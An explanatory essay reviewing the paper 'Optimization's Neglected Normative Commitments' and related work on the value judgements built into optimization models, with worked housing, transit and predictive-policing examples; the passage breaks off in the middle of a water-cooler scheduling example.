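# "Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments" by Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum: the value choices inside optimization problems

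## What does the paper claim?

In mathematical optimization, someone writes down the options, a numerical goal and the limits that an acceptable option must respect, and a computer then searches for the option with the best score. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, argue that the "optimal" decision is best only by the considerations that somebody chose to put into the problem, so calling it optimal does not show that anyone ought to take it. Each modelling choice involves a normative commitment, meaning a judgement about what matters or whose interests count, whether or not the modeller states it.

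All three authors were at Cornell Tech in New York when they presented the paper in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. Laufer has a Princeton degree in operations research, which applies mathematics to management decisions, and gave a talk at Cornell in April 2022 titled "Neglected Normative Assumptions in Applied Optimization". Laufer later studied AI ecosystems, the networks of firms, models and platforms that shape AI, and is now a senior applied scientist at Microsoft, according to the company's profile *Benjamin Laufer*. Gilbert had worked on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a numerical reward. Nissenbaum, one of Laufer's doctoral advisers, studies values in technology, including the control users lose when one device takes over another's task, as face recognition did from passwords.

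Most of the paper's examples come from logistics and management, where optimization originated. During the Second World War, planners in the United States and the Soviet Union used it to make the most of limited budgets, in areas from wood production to air force allocation. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum think their framework also helps with machine learning, which relies on optimization to train its models.

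### The formal definition

An appendix to the paper gives the standard form of an optimization problem:

> maximize f(x) over all x
>
> subject to g_i(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, k
>
> and h_j(x) = 0 for j = 1, …, l

Here x is the decision, a list of n numbers that the modeller assumes the decision-maker controls. The objective function f gives each decision a single score. The g and h conditions are the constraints. For example, a budget of $100 is written as "cost minus 100 is at most zero", and a rule that the shares of a portfolio add up to one is written as "the sum minus one equals zero". The decisions that meet every constraint form the feasible set, and the solution is the one with the highest f.

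Laufer and colleagues illustrate the parts with ordinary least squares, the usual way of drawing a straight line through scattered data. If the data are points (u, v) and the line is v = mu + b, the decision is the pair (m, b), the slope and intercept. There are no constraints, so any pair of real numbers is feasible. The objective is the sum of the squared gaps between the observed and predicted values of v. Because a smaller sum is better, one maximizes its negative to match the definition above.

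This textbook exercise contains a value choice, because somebody had to decide that squared gaps are the right measure of error. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum remark that modellers sometimes choose a measure because it is easy to compute. Suppose three deliveries took 1, 2 and 9 hours, and hold the slope at zero, so that we only need the one number b that best sums them up. Squared error gives b = 4, the mean, with a total of 9 + 4 + 25 = 38. Adding up plain distances instead gives b = 2, the median, with a total of 1 + 0 + 7 = 8, against 10 for b = 4. Each answer is optimal under its own measure. A manager has reason to prefer squared error if the nine-hour wait should weigh heavily, or plain distances if the aim is to describe the typical customer.

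### From model to decision

The paper divides the life cycle of an optimization problem into four steps: modelling, measurement, computing and application. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum adapted this scheme from similar life cycles for machine learning, and they examine each step for choices that someone using the answer would not see.

A modeller specifies the decision, the objective and the constraints before calculating anything. For example, they may represent a regulator's decision about a fine as one variable, the dollar amount. This leaves out the bureaucratic and deliberative process that produces real fines, and with it the questions of who controls the amount and whether they should.

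Measurement connects the symbols in an optimization problem to real quantities. The paper's example is a logistics company that needs to know how much fuel each delivery route takes. The company can assume that a truck always gets the same number of miles per gallon, which saves it from measuring how consumption varies with speed, traffic lights and fuel grade. To illustrate with invented figures, if a truck gets 5 miles per gallon in town and 8 on the open road, but the planner uses 6.5 throughout, a 100-mile route through town appears to need about 15 gallons and a 120-mile route around it about 18. The planner therefore sends the truck through town, which actually takes 20 gallons, while the longer route would have taken 15. The company burns more fuel than necessary, and the people along the town route get the traffic.

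The next step is computing a solution. Many realistic problems take too long to solve exactly, so analysts simplify them. One way is relaxation. For a minimization problem P, another problem Q is a relaxation if every option feasible in P is also feasible in Q, and if Q's objective is no higher than P's on those options. The minimum of Q is therefore a useful lower bound on the minimum of P, but the option that achieves it may be impossible to carry out, such as sending 3.4 trucks. Another way is an approximation algorithm, which runs in reasonable time (technically, polynomial time) and guarantees an answer within a factor α of the best. With α = 2, a delivery plan costs at most twice as much as the cheapest. Anyone who accepts such a plan has judged that this is close enough, and an analyst who never works out α may be far from the optimum without knowing it.

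In the application step, somebody concludes that the best option in the model is the right course of action in the world. This conclusion depends on assumptions about the decision's effects and how it bears on other decisions. Organizations also tend to run an optimization repeatedly, with each round's decision changing the data for the next, so the authors draw the life cycle as a loop. They add that practitioners sometimes conclude they should not use the tool at all.

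Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum derive six easily overlooked problems from these steps. The first three arise in modelling, the fourth in measurement, the fifth in computing and the sixth in application.

1. Misspecified values: the modeller leaves out something that matters, or makes it a constraint when it should have been an objective, or the reverse.
2. Problematic decision boundaries: the modeller separates decisions that depend on each other, as when a transit authority fixes its carpool lanes first and its tolls afterwards, although each affects how many people drive.
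3. Neglect of multiple agents: the objective reflects the interests of a few, as when a company board with no union members puts dividends ahead of pay.
4. Mislabelling and mismeasurement: the numbers are noisy or biased, or they record a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as health spending in place of health needs.
5. Faulty solution steps: the analyst relaxes or approximates the problem and presents the result as optimal without saying how far off it may be.
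6. "Optimal" as justification: the decision-maker offers the word as a moral reason, although with enough freedom over goal and limits one can make any decision the solution of some optimization problem.

### What "neglect" means

Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum limit their argument. They call optimization a powerful tool and do not claim that the choices built into it are inevitably problematic. They grant that some harms are too far in the future, or result from circumstances too unusual, for anyone to foresee, and that these are hard to attribute to carelessness or malice. They set aside purely descriptive models, such as those economists and biologists build with game theory to describe how agents behave, because nobody uses these to defend a particular decision. They also do not claim to have an exhaustive method for predicting harm or certifying a model as sound.

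Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum define "neglect" as "to fail to care for properly". An optimization neglects an interest or consequence that matters ethically when the people who built the model did not give it proper consideration. They think optimization is especially prone to this because it can look both objective and complete. A page that lists every variable, limit and goal gives the impression that someone has weighed everything relevant.

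Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum give the example of a custom shirt maker that minimizes the cost of its textiles and, because of the result, moves its contract to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The omission was careless if the model's designer did not know about the conditions, and deliberate if the designer did. The equations are the same in both cases, so an investigator cannot tell which it was from the model alone and needs evidence about the people behind it. This point is sound, but it means that "properly" in the definition presupposes some standard of care, and the paper supplies none of its own. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum hope that records of known failures will help others write such standards, and they leave open which norms would make an optimization legitimate. In the shirt case most readers will supply a standard without noticing, since few people defend dangerous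 factories. Where people disagree about what the modeller owed to whom, they will dispute the charge of neglect as much as the decision itself.

### Earlier critics within operations research

The title can also mean that scholars have neglected the subject, a claim that is hard to defend because operations researchers had been making much of this argument for half a century.

The best known of them is Russell Ackoff. He was president of a predecessor of INFORMS, the American professional society, in the 1950s and co-wrote one of the field's first textbooks, according to the society's obituary, *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (2009). In the 1970s he turned against what the field had become. He published *Optimization+objectivity=opt out* in 1977, followed by *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), which opens by announcing that American operations research is dead but not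 yet buried. He wrote there that the discipline's methods were increasingly inappropriate, and blamed both its "concept and practice of optimization" and "its pursuit of objectivity".

Ackoff's view of objectivity comes close to the concern in "Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments" (2023). In *Objectivity in Science (Ackoff)*, a passage reproduced by the International Society for the Systems Sciences, he defines objectivity as taking all possible values into account, not as the absence of value judgements. Science can approach this but never achieve it. On that definition, no single model with a finite list of variables could be objective. *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, a textbook Ackoff wrote with Sasieni, also treats "optimal" as relative, defining an optimal solution by the performance criterion and constraints in the model.

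C. West Churchman, Ackoff's collaborator and another founder of the field, went further towards ethics. Ormerod and Ulrich (2013), in *Operational research and ethics*, a review of the literature in eight journals, quote his 1968 statement that improving systems is "a problem of the ethics of whole systems". Churchman wanted analysts to ask whom a system should benefit, and to "sweep in" as many of the relevant people as possible before drawing its boundary. Those are the second and third of the six problems that Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum identify. In the 1980s, critics in Britain made the political objection that only rich and powerful organizations could afford operations research, which therefore failed everyone else.

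Rolfe Tomlinson, who had worked in the operational research group of Britain's National Coal Board, raised a related difficulty in *Some dangerous misconceptions concerning operational research and applied systems analysis* (1981). He allowed that models offer some guarantee of objectivity, but added that they "sometimes conceal an outrageous partiality". He argued that a different analyst, given the same situation, will produce a different problem and a different solution. Research groups find this out when staff leave halfway through a study and their replacements see the matter differently.

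Ormerod and Ulrich describe how the British Coal Corporation wanted to close mines in the 1980s that its accounts showed were losing money. Analysts could correct the accounts for sunk costs and redundancy pay and still take the corporation's view, which left out unemployment benefits, lost local taxes and the future of whole towns. The government replied that if it counted such effects for mines, it would have to prop up declining industries everywhere. The corporation's operational researchers disagreed about the closures, though they mostly sympathized with the miners.

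Ormerod and Ulrich also stated the central thesis in general form ten years before the 2023 paper. They write that all models used to advise on action are "ethical in intent", because each rests on assumptions about which ends to pursue and which values to respect. Someone who models an electricity system to minimize cost implicitly declares that low cost is a good aim there, and that the costs in the accounts are the ones relevant to society. The life cycle has a precedent too. In 1987 Saul Gass set one out for policy models, with thirteen phases from initiation to documentation.

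Laufer and colleagues cite 123 works, but none by Ackoff or Churchman, and they don't cite the 2013 review either. This matters because they end by calling for research into the normative side of optimization, much as if that research had not yet begun. A reader who relies on their paper won't learn about techniques from the older debate, such as multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people examine and weigh several goals where a single objective would hide the conflict between them.

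"Neglected" does, however, describe practice well. The discipline never agreed on the place of values in its work. Brans and Gallo, in *Ethics in OR/MS*, denied that it could stand above value judgements, while Le Menestrel and Van Wassenhove list, as one of three approaches, the position that models should be objective and that ethical values only weaken them. *Memories of Russ Ackoff* records that Ackoff's criticism drew a limited response in the United States, though more in Britain. According to Ormerod and Ulrich, even the best-known alternative methods were still not widely used after thirty or forty years, and practitioners outside universities dealt with ethical questions ad hoc, by intuition. Their review quotes the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who said in 1994 that a team might choose its objective function in an hour and then spend several person-years and millions of dollars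 modelling the consequences. It also tells of a critic who went to a conference session on health care and asked each speaker what the work meant to them as a citizen, and the speakers replied that they did not know because it was not in the study's parameters.

This testimony comes from well-placed observers, but none of them counted how often modellers leave out something important, and all of it predates the current uses of machine learning. Still, it suggests that the older critics persuaded few model builders. That is some reason to make the case again, and to make it to computer scientists, who are unlikely to have read Ackoff.

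The publisher's page for Ackoff's 1979 article listed 588 citations in 2024. Similar criticism also appears outside universities, independently of the 2023 paper. In *The Cult of Optimization*, an essay for general readers in The Ideas Letter, Phil Tinline argues that optimization favours what people can measure and lets them dismiss the rest as externalities, the costs that a decision imposes on outsiders. Tinline draws on historians, philosophers and critics of technology, and does not mention Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum.

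## What do the objective and the constraints decide, and what does "optimal" then justify?

A modeller can make a value such as safety or affordable housing a constraint, put it in the objective, or leave it out, as the shirt maker did with factory conditions. If the designer of the shirt maker's model left them out knowingly, Laufer and colleagues suspect that the model served to justify a decision that was hard to defend openly. The remedy for an omission is to add the value, but the result then depends on whether the modeller makes it a constraint or puts it in the objective.

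### Constraints and objectives

Some cities require new housing developments to include a minimum number of rent-stabilized flats. A developer who wants profit treats that number as a constraint. Constraints rule out options but don't affect the choice among the rest, so the developer picks the most profitable block that complies, which usually has only the minimum number of stabilized flats. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a man whose diet forbids added sugar. He may eat anything else he likes, and nobody can tell from the rule whether he wants to lose weight or protest against the sugar industry. They call a constraint trivial if it leaves the optimal decision unchanged, as when a city requires ten stabilized flats from a developer who would have built twenty anyway.

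Making a value such as safety the sole objective can be absurd, because the safest car is one that stays parked. Car companies advertise that they aim to build the safest cars, but they also want speed, comfort and profit, so in practice many may treat safety as a constraint on their other decisions.

An example with invented figures shows how the two forms differ. A block has 100 flats. Each market-rate flat earns a profit of 10, and each rent-stabilized flat earns 4. With s stabilized flats, the total profit is 10(100 − s) + 4s = 1000 − 6s. If the city requires at least 25 stabilized flats, a developer who maximizes profit builds exactly 25 and earns 850.

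Suppose a public housing company plans the same block with no requirement to meet, and maximizes profit plus 60√s. Because of the square root, each additional stabilized flat adds less than the one before. The 25th adds 6.06 to 60√s and the 26th adds 5.94. Each reduces profit by 6, so the company also stops at 25.

You could not tell from the two finished blocks alone which planner had built which. But the planners would build differently if the earnings gap between the two kinds of flat changed. The company's best number is (30/gap)², which gives 36 flats if the gap falls to 5 and 9 if it rises to 10, while the developer builds 25 whatever the gap.

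| Earnings gap | Profit, with at least 25 required | Profit plus 60√s | Profit plus 60√s, with at least 25 required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 36 | 36 |
| 6 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 25 | 9 | 25 |

The two forms can therefore lead to the same option today but affect the value differently when circumstances change. The city's constraint fixes the number of flats and lets their cost move with the market, whereas the company's objective fixes what the flats are worth and lets the number move. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum treat securing only the bare minimum as a weakness of constraints. This is a weakness when the gap narrows, because 11 affordable flats go unbuilt, but when the gap widens the fixed number saves 16. A planner can also use both forms, as in the last column.

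Economists measure the cost of a constraint by its shadow price, which Brown University's *Lecture 10* (2022) defines as the change in the best attainable value when the limit moves by one unit. If the city asked for 24 flats instead of 25, the developer would earn 856 instead of 850, so the shadow price is 6. The University of Toronto's *Optimization with an equality constraint* gives the example of an inspector who will overlook a small violation for a bribe. Here, the developer would gain by paying any bribe below 6 per missing flat. By insisting on the 25th flat, the city makes a normative commitment, in effect judging that flat worth at least 6 in lost profit. If the shadow price rises to 10 and the rule stays the same, the city is committed to a price of 10, which its council may never have discussed.

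Laufer and colleagues give a similar pair of options for city transport. Private companies can maximize profit under a contract that guarantees some access for low-income neighbourhoods, or a public agency can maximize access within a budget. They say that both approaches encode the same values but can lead to vastly different levels of access. Whether access differs depends on the levels the city sets for the guarantee and the budget. Suppose, again with invented figures, that serving each low-income neighbourhood loses 2 after fares. A contract for ten neighbourhoods and a budget of 20 then give the same service. If the loss falls to 1, the agency serves twenty neighbourhoods, while the companies stay at ten and keep the saving. If it rises to 4, the agency cuts back to five, while the companies still serve ten as long as they honour the contract.

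### When a weight can replace a constraint

The agreement at 25 flats follows from a general result about convex problems. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, as with a bowl. A set of options is convex if it contains everything between any two of its members.

Let x\* minimize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ ε, where f and g are convex. Under mild conditions there is a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, such that x\* also minimizes f(x) + λg(x) with no constraint. This is because the slopes of f and λg cancel at x\*, so the weighted sum is flat there, and a convex function has its minimum wherever it is flat. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) state this result for several constraints in *Position*. They add, citing Miettinen's textbook *Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization* (1999), that in convex problems an analyst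 can recover the efficient trade-offs between f and g by varying the weight.

In the housing example, f is the lost profit, 6s, and requiring 25 flats is the same as requiring √s to be at least 5. The multiplier is then 60, the weight the public company used. If we measure the requirement in flats instead, the multiplier is 6, the shadow price. With that weight, the objective is profit plus 6s, which is 1000 for every s, so every number of flats ties for best. A slightly smaller weight gives no stabilized flats, and a slightly larger one gives 100. The theorem guarantees that the constrained answer is among the best under the right weight. Further conditions, such as a strictly convex f, are needed to make it the only best answer.

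The result can fail for non-convex problems. Suppose the architect offers just three designs: one with no stabilized flats and a profit of 1000, one with 25 and a profit of 850, and one with 60 and a profit of 700. If the city requires at least 25 stabilized flats, the middle design is the most profitable one allowed. No fixed weight per flat will select it, because the weight would have to be above 6 for the middle design to beat the first and below about 4.3 for it to beat the last. A curved reward can still select it, such as 50√s, where s is the number of stabilized flats.

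Ramirez and colleagues give a continuous case in which the problem is to minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2 and ε between 0 and 1. The solution is where sin x = ε. If we minimize cos x + c sin x instead, any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which breaks the constraint, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the constraint but makes cos x larger than necessary.

Even when a suitable weight exists, it may be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the 70% target. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. A method that adjusts the weight during training until the constraint holds reached the target at 15 of 20 settings. The researchers acknowledge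 that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

Ramirez and colleagues' argument about accountability matters more here. A constraint sets a level that outsiders can check, and they can see when it is relaxed. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for technical tuning. Tenants can count 25 flats, but they are unlikely to notice that an analyst has changed 60√s to 50√s, which would cut the number to 17. Ramirez and colleagues therefore recommend constraints for non-negotiable requirements and accept weights for softer preferences. Whether a fairness standard is a non-negotiable requirement or a softer preference is still a value judgement.

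### Showing people the trade-offs

The method an analyst uses to search for a solution also involves values. In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning* (2025), the philosopher Heather Champion considers problems with several goals, such as a model's accuracy and its fairness to different groups. A solution is Pareto optimal if any improvement on one goal makes it worse on another. All three of the architect's designs are Pareto optimal.

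Champion calls a search "biased" if it uses priorities among the goals to look for one solution, and "unbiased" if it collects many Pareto-optimal solutions without ranking the goals. Champion argues that both kinds find Pareto-optimal solutions reliably, so other values have to justify the choice between them. A biased search is usually the quickest way to a single answer. An unbiased search gives finer control over the trade-off, maps the whole range of solutions more efficiently, and can take in new data without starting again.

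The evidence comes from a 2022 study by Liu and Vicente, who tested one method of each kind on predicting people's salaries while limiting disparities by gender or race. The unbiased method did better over part of the range for gender, and the biased method did better over part of the range for race. These problems were convex. On non-convex problems, Liu and Vicente could not get good enough results from the biased method to compare the two, and Champion concedes that the type of problem might favour one method. The case for treating the choice of method as open is therefore strongest for convex problems. Champion still adds to the 2023 paper, whose warnings about computing concern analysts who relax or approximate badly. Even an analyst who computes everything correctly may, by choosing the quick method, give decision-makers one answer without showing them the alternatives.

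Champion accepts that decision-makers with clear requirements can state their priorities in advance. Those who can't may do better to see the range before choosing. They might look for a "knee", a point beyond which a small gain on one goal requires a large loss on another. The block of 100 flats has no knee, since stabilizing each flat means giving up the same 6, so the people looking at the range would have to make the whole judgement themselves.

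*Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) reports that an attempt to optimize school start times in Boston failed because the people affected felt excluded. In San Francisco, Delarue and colleagues instead built interactive tools that let principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators explore the trade-offs, find out what was feasible and converge on a schedule. The two cities differ in too many ways for this to prove that the tools made the difference. People also cannot look at every possible timetable. Ten schools with three possible start times each allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 timetables, so somebody has to decide which ones to display and which goals to compare them on. If the modeller omits a value, the whole range of options will be produced without it.

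### "Optimal" as a reason

Laufer and colleagues object to calling a decision optimal without saying what the decision and the goal are. Sometimes both are clear from context, as when a sports team "optimizes draft picks". In admissions, sentencing or urban policy, where people dispute the goals, Laufer and colleagues consider using "optimal" without this explanation a category error and possibly a deliberate tactic.

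Rainer Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that it is circular to expect optimization to settle which objective is right, because an optimizer needs an objective before it can start. How much people disagree depends on the problem. Hardly anyone contests the goal or the means of predicting when a machine needs repair. People may share the goal of improving pupils' learning and still disagree about collecting extensive data on children. With political decisions, they do not even agree on what counts as "better".

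The 2023 paper's claim that any decision can be made optimal is easy to prove. Take any decision x\* and minimize the squared distance between x and x\*:

> minimize (x₁ − x₁\*)² + … + (xₙ − xₙ\*)²

The sum is never negative, and it is zero only when x = x\*. So x\* is the unique optimum, and the problem is also convex. Constraints that require each xᵢ to equal xᵢ\* give the same result, because x\* is then the only feasible option and is optimal for every objective.

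In the housing example, a developer who wanted three stabilized flats could choose an objective that makes three optimal. Profit plus k√s is highest at s = (k/12)², so setting the weight k to about 20.8 gives three flats, and the developer could present this as a balance between profit and social need. The objective "be as close as possible to three" would give the same answer, but nobody would be taken in by it. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum also point out that swapping "maximize" for "minimize" makes the worst strategy the optimal one.

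The proof is limited because it lets us choose the objective after seeing the decision. If the planners fix the objective first, most decisions are not optimal. With a gap of 6 and a weight of 60, for example, 25 is the only optimal number of stabilized flats out of 101 possibilities. Similarly, one could write a law under which any given person is guilty, but that does not make convictions under existing laws meaningless. If a housing authority publishes its objective and constraints, defends them on grounds that don't depend on the answer, and only then computes a solution, calling that solution "optimal" is informative. Anyone who prefers another plan then has to dispute the objective, the constraints, the data or the calculation.

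This is compatible with the paper's thesis, but it requires records. The equations do not show whether somebody wrote them before or after choosing the answer, or whether they tried a dozen weights and reported only one.

### A class that may be illegitimate by default

Fixing an objective in advance is of little help if it is the wrong one for the decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make this complaint in *Against Predictive Optimization* about what they call "predictive optimization", which means using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. For example, a college practises it by admitting the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades, but not by applying a hand-written test-score threshold or training a model to imitate its admissions officers. Developers of such systems fix predictive accuracy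 as their objective in advance, but the most accurate prediction need not lead to the best decision.

Wang and colleagues go further than Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum and hold that predictive optimization is "presumptively illegitimate". To test this, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from a leading machine learning conference, and the contests and datasets on Kaggle, a data science site. They found 47 potential examples and chose eight that were consequential, widespread, still in use and documented well enough to criticize.

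The eight systems inform decisions about release before trial, child welfare investigations, hiring, support for students at risk of dropping out, loans, suicide checks, extra medical care and life insurance. Wang and colleagues identify seven flaws:

- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out because the student plans to move to another city, in which case help with schoolwork won't prevent it.
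- Developers predict a proxy, such as arrests in place of crime.
- The people in the training data differ from those the system is used on. Some courts use a pretrial tool where the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in its data, and detain too many people as a result.
- Nobody can predict individual lives very accurately. Dressel and Farid found that a model with two pieces of information nearly matched COMPAS, a pretrial tool with access to 137.
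- Technical fixes can't remove unequal performance. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a system whose scores mean the same risk in both will generally produce unequal rates of false alarms.
- People need a way to contest decisions, and a proper appeals process would consume much of the promised saving. A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud.
- People adapt to the measure. Under one proposed score for allocating kidneys, patients whose kidneys failed younger would have been likelier to get a transplant, which gave them less reason to look after their kidneys.

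Wang and colleagues report evidence for all seven flaws in all eight systems. In their February 2023 draft, the evidence is concrete for 22 of the 56 combinations. For the other 34, including all seven for the life insurance system, it is partial or circumstantial, meaning that it comes from a closely related system or from their own analysis. They attribute the gaps largely to secretive developers and a lack of research, which is plausible, but secrecy is not evidence of a flaw. They also chose prominent and consequential systems, partly from news coverage, so we cannot infer from these eight how common the flaws are elsewhere. Their general claim relies more on the argument that the flaws arise from modelling steps that all such systems share.

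Wang and colleagues call predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that the burden of proof should move to developers. They argue that developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, and the public accepted them on that basis, so a system that fails to deliver these things lacks a minimum condition of legitimacy. Until now, civil society has had to prove harm case by case. Developers should instead have to answer 27 questions before deployment. The presumption is weaker when the stakes are low, as with a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday, and stronger when the decision imposes a burden or people have no alternative. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, their thesis is that predictive optimization fails "on its own terms".

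Later evidence suggests that some systems could meet that burden. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results. Laufer and all four people who wrote "Against Predictive Optimization" are among the many contributors to this working paper. In a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, though the trial tested the whole programme, not the predictions alone. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts found weak or no effects. A widely used hospital model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

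Liu and colleagues want institutions to judge predictive systems by what happens to people after deployment, and to compare them with what the institution would do otherwise. Without a model, an agency may ration housing vouchers by categories that combine local ties, health needs and notions of who deserves help, and judges may make pretrial decisions at their own discretion. A predictive system could be better than these practices despite having several of the seven flaws, or worse despite avoiding most of them.

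## How can a correctly solved problem still give a bad decision?

A decision can turn out badly even when a computer finds the true optimum, because the modeller may have drawn the problem too narrowly, counted too few people's interests or measured the wrong quantity. Laufer and colleagues list these failures together with mistakes in the solving itself, but some are technical errors and others are value problems. A technical error makes the decision bad by the decision-maker's own goals, so they would want to correct it once someone pointed it out, and better modelling can fix it. When the decision serves those goals well but other people have reason to object, the problem is one of values, and it remains until someone changes the goal.

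### Decisions that depend on each other

Laufer and colleagues give the example of a transit authority that decides on its carpool lanes before it sets its tolls. The toll affects how much a carpool lane helps, and the lanes affect how much money the tolls raise.

Invented figures show what can go wrong. Suppose the highway carries this many thousand people an hour:

| | $2 toll | $6 toll |
|---|---|---|
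| No carpool lane | 50 | 48 |
| One carpool lane | 45 | 60 |

At today's $2 toll, few people share cars and a carpool lane would be half empty, so the authority decides against one. Without a carpool lane, a higher toll only drives people away, so the toll stays at $2. The authority has answered both questions correctly, but it carries 50,000 people when it could carry 60,000 with a higher toll and a carpool lane together. Reconsidering each decision separately doesn't help, because neither change is worth making alone.

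This is a technical error, since the authority does worse by its own measure. Solving the two decisions together would fix it but could also expose a value problem. The table records how many people travel but not who they are, and a $6 toll is hardest on those who can neither afford it nor share a car.

### Decisions that change their own data

The 2023 paper uses PredPol as its example of a repeated optimization that shapes its own data. PredPol was a commercial program that forecast where crime was likely so that police could patrol there. It treated crimes like earthquakes that set off aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raised the forecast for its area. Some of those incidents were recorded only because officers had been sent to the area and found them.

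Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this with an urn of coloured balls. Their model has one police officer and two areas, A and B.

1. The urn starts with a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, send the officer to the matching area and put the ball back.
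3. If the officer finds a crime there, the police add another ball of the same colour. The chance of finding one is λ_A in A and λ_B in B.
4. The next day's draw uses the new mix of balls.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random level, with odds that depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The police never find out that the areas are alike, because they learn little about the one they rarely visit.

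If the rates differ, the urn favours the area with more crime. With n_A red and n_B black balls, the chance that the next added ball is red is

> n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

Suppose the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. When the urn is evenly split, the next added ball is black with probability 11/21, or 52.4%, slightly more than black's current share. The probability also exceeds black's share at every other mix, so black keeps gaining. Ensign and colleagues prove that its share tends to 100%. Their goal is to divide police in proportion to crime, which would give B only 52.4% of the visits.

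The proof concerns the long run, which is too far off to matter when the rates are this close. Whenever the number of red balls grows by a factor of k, the number of black balls grows by a factor of roughly k^1.1. If the two colors started even, the number of red balls would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before black balls made up 90% of the total. In any real city with areas this similar, the split would depend mostly on the old records and early luck.

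The takeover is much faster when the areas differ more and old records drop out of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use that would justify sending 56.7% of police to the busier one. When each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, the simulated police ended up going only to that area.

Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the police patrol, so they weaken the feedback loop. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of the police, an error of 3 percentage points instead of 43. The danger is therefore greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug crimes.

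The researchers also propose a correction in which police who go to A 90% of the time discard 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. This brought the simulated urns close to the correct split. Simulations of PredPol's prediction method fluctuated widely without the correction. With it, they stayed around the right ratio but remained noisy. The correction may fail if officers or residents record crime more fully in one area than the other.

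The runaway loop is a technical error if a police chief wants patrols to match crime. But suppose the chief wants to discover as many crimes as possible. With crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, sending the officer to B every day finds 110 crimes in 1,000 days, while the proportional split finds about 105. Constant patrols in B are then optimal, and correcting the data won't resolve residents' objections to them, because the the patrols follow from the chief's goal.

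*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (The Markup, 2023) compared 23,631 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, by PredPol, which was renamed Geolitica in 2021, with crime reports from 2018. Fewer than 100 matched, a success rate below half a percent. The program made about 80 forecasts a day in a city that never recorded more than 22 crimes in one day, so most of its forecasts would have gone unmatched even if it had predicted every crime. Plainfield officials told The Markup that they never used the forecasts to direct patrols. The result is therefore evidence of poor prediction but not of a feedback loop, which requires officers to follow the forecasts.

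SoundThinking, a police technology company, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but said it had bought none of the crime-prediction code. It already had its own patrol product, ResourceRouter. According to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2024, ResourceRouter uses "AI-driven analysis" to send officers to a spot within their beat, often for 15 minutes. SoundThinking still listed the product in its August 2026 *Form 8-K*.

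### Whose interests and whose control

Laufer and colleagues suggest that the company board that puts dividends ahead of pay might spend more on wages if it included union members. Either board could solve its optimization problem perfectly. The choice between dividends and wages is a value problem, because a board that favours investors has made no mistake by its own standards, and more accurate data would only help it pursue the same goal.

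The choice of decision variables can also favour one side. A workforce scheduling model might have a variable that is 1 if a worker takes a certain shift and 0 if not, with the computer choosing the value. This treats the worker's time as the employer's to allocate. Laufer and colleagues point to models that assume employers can assign staff as freely as contractors, or base layoffs on performance scores without human judgement. Whether employers should have that control is a question of values, but a model can also be wrong about whether they have it. If enough workers swap shifts or quit, the optimal schedule will fail.

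People outside the organization can also bear externalities, such as a factory's pollution of a river. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, propose six steps for bringing them into the problem:

1. Write down the original problem, which reflects the goals of the people in charge.
2. Identify everyone affected and what they want, and classify each unexpected effect as a benefit or a drawback.
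3. Find the cause, which may be ignorance, error or a preference for short-term gains.
4. Put a number on the effect, or limit it, with a tool such as cost-benefit analysis, a tax or a cap.
5. Trace how the effect spreads and feeds back through the wider system.
6. Decide at which level to deal with it: physical operations, rules, day-to-day monitoring or long-term strategy.

Their main example is an office that assigns its employees time slots for visiting the water cooler. Each employee gets one slot, and each slot has a maximum capacity. If n_j people have slot j and L_j is the cost of the resulting delay, the company's original problem is to

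> minimize L₁(n₁) + … + L_k(n_k)

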